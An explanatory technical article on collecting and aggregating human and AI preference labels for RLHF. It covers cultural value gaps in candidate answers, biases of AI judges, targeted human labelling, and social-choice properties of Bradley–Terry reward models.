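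The 41% figure probably overstates the gap, because it leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default answer. Participants did so 35% of the time in India, 45% in Brazil, 51% in France, 53% in Italy and 61% in the United States. The researchers excluded these choices because the default answer usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, so people with those leanings had two suitable options and everyone else had one. But the exclusion also discards evidence that many people liked what the model normally writes. With the default answers included, scores shift towards self-expression, although a significant share of people in every country remain on the survival side.

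The most important figure for anyone collecting comparisons is how often a candidate set contains the missing kind of answer. The usual method is to sample each answer independently from a model, with some randomness in the choice of words. Averaged across the models, only 15% of sets of four produced this way contained a traditional answer, and only 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, did not reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values expressed.

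Mixing models helps less than expected because they tend to write similar things. Zhang and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang and colleagues gathered 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that different models often gave very similar answers. Changing the language sometimes helped. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. When asked in English for an introduction to a paper about Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity, while its introduction in Hindi stressed that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

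### Why more annotators cannot fill the gap

The Bradley–Terry model shows why hiring more people does not solve this problem. Suppose an answer's score has two parts:

r = q + w · t

Here t is 1 if the answer draws on traditional values and 0 if it does not, w is how much the annotators care about that, and q covers everything else. Training uses only the gap between two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + w · (t(A) − t(B))

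If neither answer is traditional, the last term is zero whatever the value of w, so every possible w fits the annotators' choices equally well. More comparisons of the same kind would improve the estimate of q but give no information about w. The finished reward model will still score traditional answers, but those scores will be guesses based on unrelated features of the text.

Showing people more independently sampled answers would eventually work, but they would have to read many more. If every answer were equally likely to be traditional, a 15% rate for sets of four would imply a chance of about 4% per answer. An annotator would then have to read about 23 answers per prompt before 60% of the sets contained a traditional one. If the chance varies from prompt to prompt, as it probably does, the annotator would need to read more than 23.

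### Asking for answers that differ

The models can write traditional answers when asked, so Zhang and colleagues gave a single model the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and had it write all four in one output. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The model can take its earlier answers into account and write something different, whereas with independent sampling it writes each answer without access to the others and keeps producing its usual one.

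The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction mentioned neither value.

The researchers then tested whether the new sets made a preference easier to learn. They paired about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately different answers from Llama 3.3 70B. An AI judge stood in for an annotator with one fixed preference, such as always favouring the more traditional answer. They used four methods to train models on the judge's choices. The same judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so a 50% win rate means that training did not shift the model towards the preference.

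The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Prompting means showing the model ten of the judge's choices as examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are alternatives to PPO, and a later section compares them.

| Preference to learn | Method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
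|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompting | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Traditional | Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| Traditional | DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Traditional | GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% |
| Survival | Prompting | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Survival | Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 61% | 74% |
| Survival | DPO | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Survival | GRPO | 49% | 65% | 80% |

Training barely moved the policy towards either value when it used independent answers from one model. Answers from 21 models helped a little. Deliberately different answers from one model helped much more, and they also strengthened values that the models already favoured, raising the result for self-expression from 68% to 96% with DPO. When Zhang and colleagues used prompting to teach survival values, however, the 8B model did worse with the deliberately different answers than with those from 21 models. This is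 an exception to their claim that the gains covered every method and value.

The GRPO comparison is not entirely fair either, because the researchers set the KL penalty separately for each case to prevent some runs from collapsing. For survival values on the 8B model, β was 0.4 with independent answers and 0.1 with deliberately different ones, which left the second model freer to change. DPO showed a similar improvement with the same β for all three datasets on this model, so the candidate sets probably account for most of the effect.

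This is strong evidence that ordinary candidate sets can fail to reveal a preference. The simulated annotator was consistent, and the training methods still could not learn its preference. It is weaker evidence that the new method serves real people better. The same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, and it measured only whether an answer had moved towards a value, not whether anyone would prefer that answer. Its accuracy was 80–91% on the survey's labelled answers, and 86% and 78% on PRISM answers for the two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues regard the improvement as less firmly established than the failure, because they tested only two broad dimensions. The survey was also limited to five countries.

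Meta used the method to build an open dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, the annotator saw three deliberately different answers and one default answer. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how far opinions on one prompt diverge. In PRISM, only one person judged each conversation.

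### Why nationality is a weak guide

Zhang and colleagues' survey gives little support for treating cultural difference as a matter of collecting enough data from each country. People differed a great deal within each of the five countries, but the distributions of preferences looked much alike across them, and the two value dimensions did not explain differences between countries on these prompts. An American who wants a traditional answer may have more in common, on this point, with many Indians than with an American neighbour.

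Evidence from values surveys seems to suggest the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues used the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They trained a simple classifier on the answers of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and it identified a person's country correctly 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The two findings are compatible because many small differences, added together, can reveal where someone comes from even if country poorly predicts any one answer. The questions also differ, since values surveys cover God, abortion and national pride, while Zhang and colleagues asked about travel plans and writing help. Country probably matters more for a chatbot's answers on religion than for its travel advice.

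People in a single country can be deeply divided. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 national survey of young people in Malaysia in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Treating either view as the "Malaysian preference" would misrepresent about half of the respondents.

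Chua and colleagues also asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. The researchers argue that the answers reflect different but equally legitimate points of view. For example, the country's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

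However, the 79% is not good evidence for that argument. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved answer. The study does show that asking people to choose a single winner can hide how many answers they would have accepted. The section on reward models covers how to combine preferences that really do conflict.

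### Designing a sample

The first decision is whom the sample should represent. Meta originally wanted the annotators for Community Alignment to match the people who use generative AI in each country, who are younger and better connected than the population as a whole. That may suit a product team, but it suits a public body less well because a model can affect people who never use it.

The recruitment channel limits who can take part. When Agarwal and colleagues wanted people to evaluate their models, Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Meta gave its vendor demographic targets and still missed them. In India, 69% of its annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Annotators everywhere had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff checked written explanations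 in English. This requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education. In the United States, 77% of the annotators had completed at least a degree or similar qualification. A second round of recruitment helped, and the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

It usually pays to spread the work over many people. Judgements by one person resemble each other, so they say less about a population than the same number from different people. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent judgements as

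n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the number of judgements each one makes, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Then 10,000 comparisons from 30 people are worth about 290 independent ones, and the same number from 1,000 people is worth about 5,300. However long the 30 people work, the figure can never exceed 300. A large group costs more to train, though: everyone who worked on Community Alignment had to complete ten practice tasks. Teams that want to adapt a model to individuals also need many judgements from each person.

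A team that wants to report on subgroups needs enough people in each. The margin of error on a percentage is about ten points for a subgroup of 100 people, six for 300 and two for 3,000. These figures assume a random sample, which crowd platforms do not provide.

Letting annotators write their own prompts brings in subjects that the researchers would not have thought of, but then nobody can tell whether two people disagreed or merely asked about different things. Community Alignment uses both prompts written by annotators and prompts given to them. Instructions with detailed criteria, like those NVIDIA's annotators followed, make judgements more consistent by replacing some of the annotator's preferences with the buyer's. PRISM and Community Alignment asked for personal opinions instead, which is the better choice when the aim is to find out how people differ. Either way, a team that stores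 an anonymous identifier and basic background details with every comparison can check later whose preferences it has recorded.

Values surveys can reach people whom the platforms miss, because their interviewers work face to face with nationally representative samples. Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's survey answers into realistic requests, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, each between replies that differ on the value in question. But the respondents never saw the replies, so the recorded preferences are a model's inferences from their survey answers.

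Candidate sets are the cheapest part of the design to improve. Before paying any annotators, a team can generate a few hundred sets, note which points of view appear in them and change the instruction if a point of view is missing. It should probably keep a default answer in each set, as Meta did in its first rounds, so that the reward model also learns from the policy's usual output.

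## Using AI judgements in place of human ones

A language model can replace a human annotator by reading two answers and indicating which is better. Researchers call these comparisons AI feedback. They can train a reward model on them just as they would on human comparisons, at a small fraction of the price. But because one model makes every judgement, its mistakes can repeat across the dataset, whereas different people's mistakes would partly cancel out.

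### How a judge model produces a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a procedure they used at Google, with the company's PaLM 2 models as judges. For two summaries of a Reddit post, it works like this:

1. The prompt opens with instructions. A short version just asks which summary is better. A long version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human annotators would.
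2. The judge receives the post and both summaries, and writes an explanation of which is better.
3. The software adds the explanation to the prompt and reads off the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token. It rescales them to add up to one.
4. The software repeats all this with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the two results.

Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, and the label is "A, 60%". The reward model's loss then counts both outcomes in proportion:

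loss = −[0.6 · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.4 · log σ(r(B) − r(A))]

This is lowest when A scores 0.41 points more than B, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 60% preference.

The order in which two summaries are shown strongly affects weak judges. When the order was swapped, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. In these cases, the largest usually favoured the first position and the smallest the second. Averaging the results from both orders cancels this bias, but if a judge responds only to position, the averaged label is near 50% and doesn't show which summary is better.

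The size of the judge model affected agreement with human choices more than the wording of the prompt did. On summaries, the largest model agreed with humans 78% of the time and the smallest 63%. Asking for an explanation raised agreement by about one percentage point. Adding eight worked examples to the long instructions lowered it from 77% to 70%.

The instructions can also be a constitution, a written list of principles. Anthropic introduced this two-stage approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against a principle from the list and rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewrites. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers against a principle, and the developers train the reward model on its labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Lambert traces how the same method later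 spread from comparisons to rubrics.

### The comparison with human feedback

Lee and colleagues tested AI labels directly against human ones, which Anthropic did not do. They trained policies that differed in whether humans or an AI had labelled the reward model's data. Human evaluators then compared the policies' outputs with those of a supervised fine-tuned model.

| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
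|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (fine-tuned model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators who compared the two policies' answers side by side had no clear preference on summaries or helpfulness. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned model, and adjusting for length cut their win rates against it to a still similar 59% and 61%.

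The AI and human labels differed more than the policies trained with them. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices of helpful replies with 68% accuracy, against 76% for those trained on human labels. On summaries, the AI judge's 78% agreement with human annotators is not directly comparable with the 73–77% agreement between people that Lee and colleagues cite, because they tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident, which are easier to judge.

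The paper is also the source of the often-repeated prices of $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI one. Lee and colleagues estimated the human figure by multiplying Google Cloud's 2023 list price for text classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, by the 304 words in an average post with two summaries. The AI figure is GPT-4's 2023 price for two passes over an 830-token prompt, although PaLM 2 made the labels. Neither figure includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the judge.

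Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, omits this context, giving $0.67 as the upper bound for complex evaluations and expert domains and using it to price a million Llama 2 comparisons at $670,000. The figure is a price for reading a Reddit post and two short summaries, and is about a quarter of the $2.70 in the crowd budget above.

### Where AI labels match human ones

AI labels do best on questions with right or wrong answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* relabelled a set of carefully verified comparisons using four methods and measured how often each method agreed with the verified labels.

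| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The AI judges trailed people by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones, the pairs that most need human preferences. The combined methods probably look a little better than they are, because the people who verified the labels also used search engines and AI tools, and the examples came from the same verified set.

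Filtering a sample of comparisons with AI judges alone raised the reward models' average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while filtering with people raised it by 2.3 points.

Judges that reason at length do better on hard objective questions. On JudgeBench, a test built from difficult problems with known answers, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75% at its low reasoning setting and 86% at its high one, while GPT-4o scored 60%. At the high setting, o3-mini was right on every coding pair, where extra reasoning can uncover a bug, but on only 68% of the knowledge pairs, where it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. These are 2025 models, and current ones are stronger. The Skywork developers could not afford to run the best reasoning models across their dataset and left open how far such judges would close the gap.

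### Length, familiarity and the judge's own answers

AI judges tend to favour long answers, but people do too, so the useful measure is how much more often a judge chooses the longer answer than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) calculates this difference by comparing judges with human labels in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Yoruba. A team can make a similar correction with the regression in *Skewed Score* (2025), which estimates a judge's preference for length separately from the quality of the models it is judging.

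It is harder to establish whether judges favour their own answers, because a strong model's answers may actually be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores as the reference and still finds strong self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Controlling for length barely changed these results. *PRIMEAPE* also subtracts the preferences of six unrelated judges, and most of the related pairs it tests still show a bias.

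*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a less worrying explanation for self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem often chooses a wrong answer, which is sometimes its own. Using models of matching ability as a baseline removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Raw figures therefore exaggerate the bias, but it is real in some models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 7 of 11 models still favoured themselves by a statistically significant margin.

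*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models favour their own answers even when they judge against a rubric, and that this bias grows with the answer's length on tests of medical and coding ability. For medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) proposes comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give that answer. A model that writes strong answers therefore does not count as biased merely for ranking them highly. Because the comparison is with other models rather than doctors, it can show that the choice of judge changes the verdict, but not which verdict is medically right.

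Self-preference distorts rankings of models more than it distorts RLHF, where the candidate answers often come from a single policy, so the judge is not comparing its own answers with another model's. A related bias towards familiar text may matter more. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), some researchers think self-preference arises because judges favour text they would have been likely to write themselves. A policy trained on labels from such a judge would drift towards the judge's style, whatever the source of the candidates. Adding more judges helps only if they differ, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, as well as models from their own family.

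### Sending only the hard pairs to people

If AI judges handle easy pairs well, a team can save its human labelling budget for the hard ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to find the hard pairs. They train it on GPT-4o's labels for all the pairs, then sort the pairs by how strongly it supports GPT-4o's choice.

At the top of the list, the reward model and the AI label agree strongly, and the label is usually right. At the very bottom, the reward model strongly contradicts the label, so the software reverses it automatically. People label the pairs just above these. The next reward model trains on the AI labels from the upper part of the list and on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more weight. The cycle then starts again.

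Xu and colleagues ran this on a quarter of each of two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (161,000 pairs) and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries (93,000 pairs). They then used the final reward model to label the rest.

| | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs labelled by people | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
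| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate of policy trained on GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate with the same number of human labels, placed at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate with human labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are against a supervised fine-tuned model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Targeting the human labels clearly beat placing them at random. The claim that 6–7% of the human labelling works as well as all of it is much less secure, because the experiment collected no new human labels. It used labels from stored datasets, after Xu and colleagues had reversed those that a reward model trained on the full set disagreed with (25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels). That makes the labels unusually easy for another reward model to predict. Real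 annotators would also be least reliable on the hard pairs that this method sends them.

In the appendix, policies trained on the original, unreversed human labels won 51.0% and 59.4% of the time, hardly better than those trained on GPT-4o's labels. Much of the apparent advantage of human labels in this study came from cleaning them.

A team can also route pairs by the judge's confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that judges are overconfident when asked how sure they are. The researchers instead show the judge five sets of past choices, each from a different annotator, and use the agreement among its verdicts as the measure of confidence. With 500 human-labelled pairs, they find the confidence level above which the judge meets a chosen rate of agreement with the human majority. Their system passes doubtful pairs to a stronger model and leaves any that remain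 doubtful unjudged. For summaries and a 90% target, it judged 56% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 judging every pair never met it. A team could give the unjudged pairs to people.

An AI judge may be uncertain because it has too little evidence of what people prefer or because people are divided, and only the first is worth paying experts to resolve. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two by estimating how much evidence supports each of the judge's predictions. The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the items went to experts, choosing those where the judge lacked evidence removed 83% more error than choosing those with the greatest overall uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did about as well, so a team can start with that.

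Lail also shows why a judge's stated confidence is a poor guide. A recent OpenAI model had to predict the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained nothing useful and 15 when it gave the answer almost exactly.

How a team combines human and AI labels also matters. Lee and colleagues pooled the two and gained nothing over human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead uses the human labels to estimate and correct the judge's bias, which works better than pooling. *ABC-Align* (2026) explains that pooling does worse because a judge's errors are systematic, so more AI labels do not average them away. It also cites a proof that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, AI labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed for an unbiased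 result. Training can tolerate some bias, so this limit does not rule out savings like those in *RLTHF*, but it does apply to anyone using AI judges to evaluate a leading model.

Annotators who see the AI's label may also stop checking it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes deliberately including some wrong AI labels to test whether annotators catch them. A simpler method is to hide the AI's label until the annotator has chosen.

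### Do AI judges narrow the range of preferences?

An AI judge can exaggerate a majority preference even when it correctly identifies the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a grieving user and 40% prefer a religious one. A reward model trained on comparisons from a random sample of them would score the secular reply 0.41 points higher. If it were trained instead on a judge that gives the secular reply a 95% probability of being preferred every time, the gap would be 2.94 points. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either reply, the ideal policy writes the secular reply 1.5 times as often as the religious one under the human labels, and 19 times as often under the judge's. A test of agreement with the majority would miss this difference, because it would mark the judge's choice correct.

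In Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey, leading models' own answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. If the same models rate familiar text more highly when they act as judges, they would reinforce that lean. This is an inference, because the survey measured the answers models write, not how they judge answers.

AI judges can follow a preference that someone has spelled out, which partly supports the reply that a judge can take whatever view its instructions describe. Zhang and colleagues' AI judge could usually pick out the more traditional answer when told to favour it. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* developers saw better AI labels in early experiments when they wrote out the preference that applied to each pair.

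AI judges look much weaker at a different task, knowing what a group prefers. In Lail's sentence test, the judge had to predict how 100 annotators would divide among three labels. Its error amounted to putting roughly 24 of every 100 people in the wrong category, about three times the 8 or so expected from chance differences between samples of annotators. The judge's average stated confidence was above 90.

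In Jung and colleagues' experiments, examples of real people's choices did surprisingly little to help GPT-4 agree with the majority. It agreed on 73.4% of general chat comparisons when it saw individual annotators' past choices, and on 72.0% when the choices in those examples were random. The examples did more to bring its confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

Neither experiment grouped people by country or religion, so they test the general skill but not its application to cultural groups. However skilled the judge, an instruction to judge "as a Malaysian would" has no single right answer when young Malaysians divide almost evenly on a central political question, as the previous section described. A judge can follow a narrower instruction, such as "prefer replies that draw on the user's faith", but people from the group have to confirm that they want it.

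### Checking a judge before trusting it

A judge should agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. If a person's choice is right with probability p and the judge's with probability q, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

If p is 0.8, as the repeated comparisons implied earlier, two people agree 68% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with a person 74% of the time, and a perfect judge does so 80% of the time. Agreement well above 80% suggests that the judge shares people's biases, such as a preference for longer answers, or that someone has removed the hard pairs.

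A sample of 500 pairs is enough for a useful check, because it gives a margin of error of about four percentage points on an agreement rate of 75%.

1. Draw the pairs from the current policy's answers, and have three people judge each one without seeing the AI's choice. Include at least 100 pairs judged by each group whose preferences matter. A sample of that size can reveal only a large failure.
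2. Run the judge in both orders and count how often it sticks to a position. If it does so much more than the 18% of PaLM 2's largest model, try another judge.
3. Compare the judge's agreement with individuals to the individuals' agreement with one another, separately for each group and each kind of prompt. Use people for any category where the judge falls clearly short.
4. Look at the pairs where people chose the shorter answer. A judge that does badly on these is rewarding length.
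5. If the candidates come from several models, compare the judge's win rates for its own family with the human ones.
6. Set a confidence threshold on half of the sample and test it on the other half. Send pairs below the threshold to people.
7. Repeat the check on fresh pairs whenever the judge changes or the policy's answers have moved noticeably.

The costs below are for 10,000 comparisons, at the earlier prices of $8 for three crowd judgements and $129 for three expert ones. Each AI label costs $0.20, GPT-4's 2023 price for two passes over 3,000 tokens, each with a 200-token explanation. The mixed design sends a fifth of the pairs to people.

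| | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every pair | $80,000 | $1,290,000 |
| AI judge after a 500-pair check | $6,000 | $66,500 |
| The same, with 2,000 pairs sent to people | $22,000 | $324,500 |

Doubling the price of the AI labels would add only $2,000 to either mixed budget. The total depends mainly on the share of pairs that people label, and only the check can show how large that share should be. If the judge fails a crowd check, the check will have cost about $4,100, but the 500 human comparisons can still be used for training.

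## Fitting one reward model to people who disagree

Training turns the annotators' comparisons into a single score for each answer. Averaging works when annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes, but when they want different things, the score usually favours the larger group. Lambert points out that the same score also has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with any influence from the annotators' culture and the wording of the task.

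### How a 60% majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 between the two scores. Nothing is lost at this point, because a gap of 0.405 converts back into a 60% preference. The minority disappears in the next stage, when the ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). With β at 0.05 and a reference model that is indifferent between the two answers, the policy favours A by

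exp(0.405 / 0.05) = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,300 to 1

Four in ten annotators wanted B, but the policy writes it about 0.03% of the time. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive that when a share p of people prefer one of two answers, the probability that the policy gives that answer is proportional to p^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. At β = 0.1, the 60/40 split among annotators becomes 58 to 1 in the policy's answers.

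A large β does not solve the problem. With β at 1, the policy reproduces the 60/40 split only if the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, which is rare. If the reference model writes B ten times as often as A, the policy will still write B nearly seven times as often, even though the majority prefers A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace both problems to the KL penalty. They call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

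Real training runs stop well short of the ideal policy, so the ratio shouldn't be expected to be exactly 3,300, but the direction matches what people observe. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

Labelling each pair by majority vote, a common way of cleaning data, makes the effect stronger. With three judges per pair, a 60% preference for A produces labels that favour A 65% of the time. The reward gap grows to 0.61, and the ratio at the same β rises from 3,300 to about 200,000.

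### What kind of vote the reward model takes

With only two answers, the majority's favourite gets the higher score. With three or more, the result depends on how the votes are combined, which is the subject of social choice theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others.

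Training raises an answer's score when the answer wins more often than the reward model predicts, and lowers it when the answer wins less often. The scores settle when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one, so answers with higher win rates get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

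*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of 23 people ranking three answers to show how much the choice of rule for combining rankings matters.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. Borda counting gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. People prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one and B wins.

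Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda count. With β at 0.05 and a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, the ideal policy writes C about three times as often as B and 340 times as often as A. It writes B about 100 times as often as A, although a majority prefers A to B. If the developers first convert the votes into majority labels, each answer wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify this as Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. A team that switches from individual votes to majority labels therefore changes its voting rule, probably without meaning to.

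The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's preferences among three or more options can meet three conditions unless one person decides the whole ranking. The method must always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. In practice, voting rules give up the third condition, so the order of two answers can depend on which other answers annotators saw.

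This matters for language models because candidate sets sampled from one model are full of near-copies, which can change the ranking. Take the 60/40 split again and add B′, a slightly clumsier version of B that everybody ranks just below it. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other two. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B′, an average of 70%, so B now scores higher than A although nobody has changed their mind. This happens whenever more than 80% of people prefer B to B′. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in a crowded cluster, but someone has to decide which answers count as close.

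Borda counting respects unanimity, at least when every answer can have any score. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so even that guarantee can fail. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a reward model that trains only a final linear layer on fixed features of the text. In a constructed example with six answers and two blocs of annotators, everyone prefers one particular answer to another, but the fitted scores reverse that order. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting the large differences can mean getting a small one wrong. The scores also contradict a complete ranking that most annotators share and that the model could have represented.

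This proof uses a constructed example to show that failure is possible. It does not show how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference, and most developers train the whole network rather than one layer. Ge and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies both conditions and describe their results as theoretical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry fitting does, though still only for linear models.

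Another approach doesn't use a score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. For the 23 people above, that policy would write B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, the Borda winner, only 9%. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for people's average satisfaction. The method can handle cycles in people's preferences, but it doesn't protect minorities. If people split 60/40 in favor of A and there is no penalty, the policy writes A every time.

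### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. Including it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 units, but answers that include it lose four comparisons in five, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out.

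If each person makes only one comparison, then no matter how many people take part, a population that doesn't care between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. Collecting a second comparison from each person is a small change for a team that already stores an anonymous identifier with each judgement.

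Forcing a choice of one winner also hides ties. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants accepted more than one of the three answers in 70% of cases, and 44 of the 107 prompts had no single top answer. Participants accepted answers fairly evenly across the first, second and third positions (212, 220 and 193 times). But when the researchers picked one winner per prompt, the first position won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14.

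Chua and colleagues read this as evidence that choosing a single winner distorts what people support. As with the study's main result, random acceptance at the participants' average rate would produce similar numbers. If the software also broke ties in favour of the earlier position, the expected wins would be about 56, 31 and 19. A reward model trained on those winners would have learned a preference that came mostly from the tie-breaking.

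### Keeping a spread of answers

The most direct remedy for the 60/40 problem is to change the penalty. Slocum and colleagues note that the KL penalty both keeps answers close to what the reference model would write and rewards variety, and they give variety its own coefficient, α. The probability of an answer is then proportional to p^(1/α), and setting α to 1 restores the 60/40 split if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Xiao and colleagues use a similar method that replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. On Llama 2 7B, it cut the distance between the policy's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29%. The method was designed to reduce this distance, so the result confirms that it works as intended but doesn't show that users are happier.

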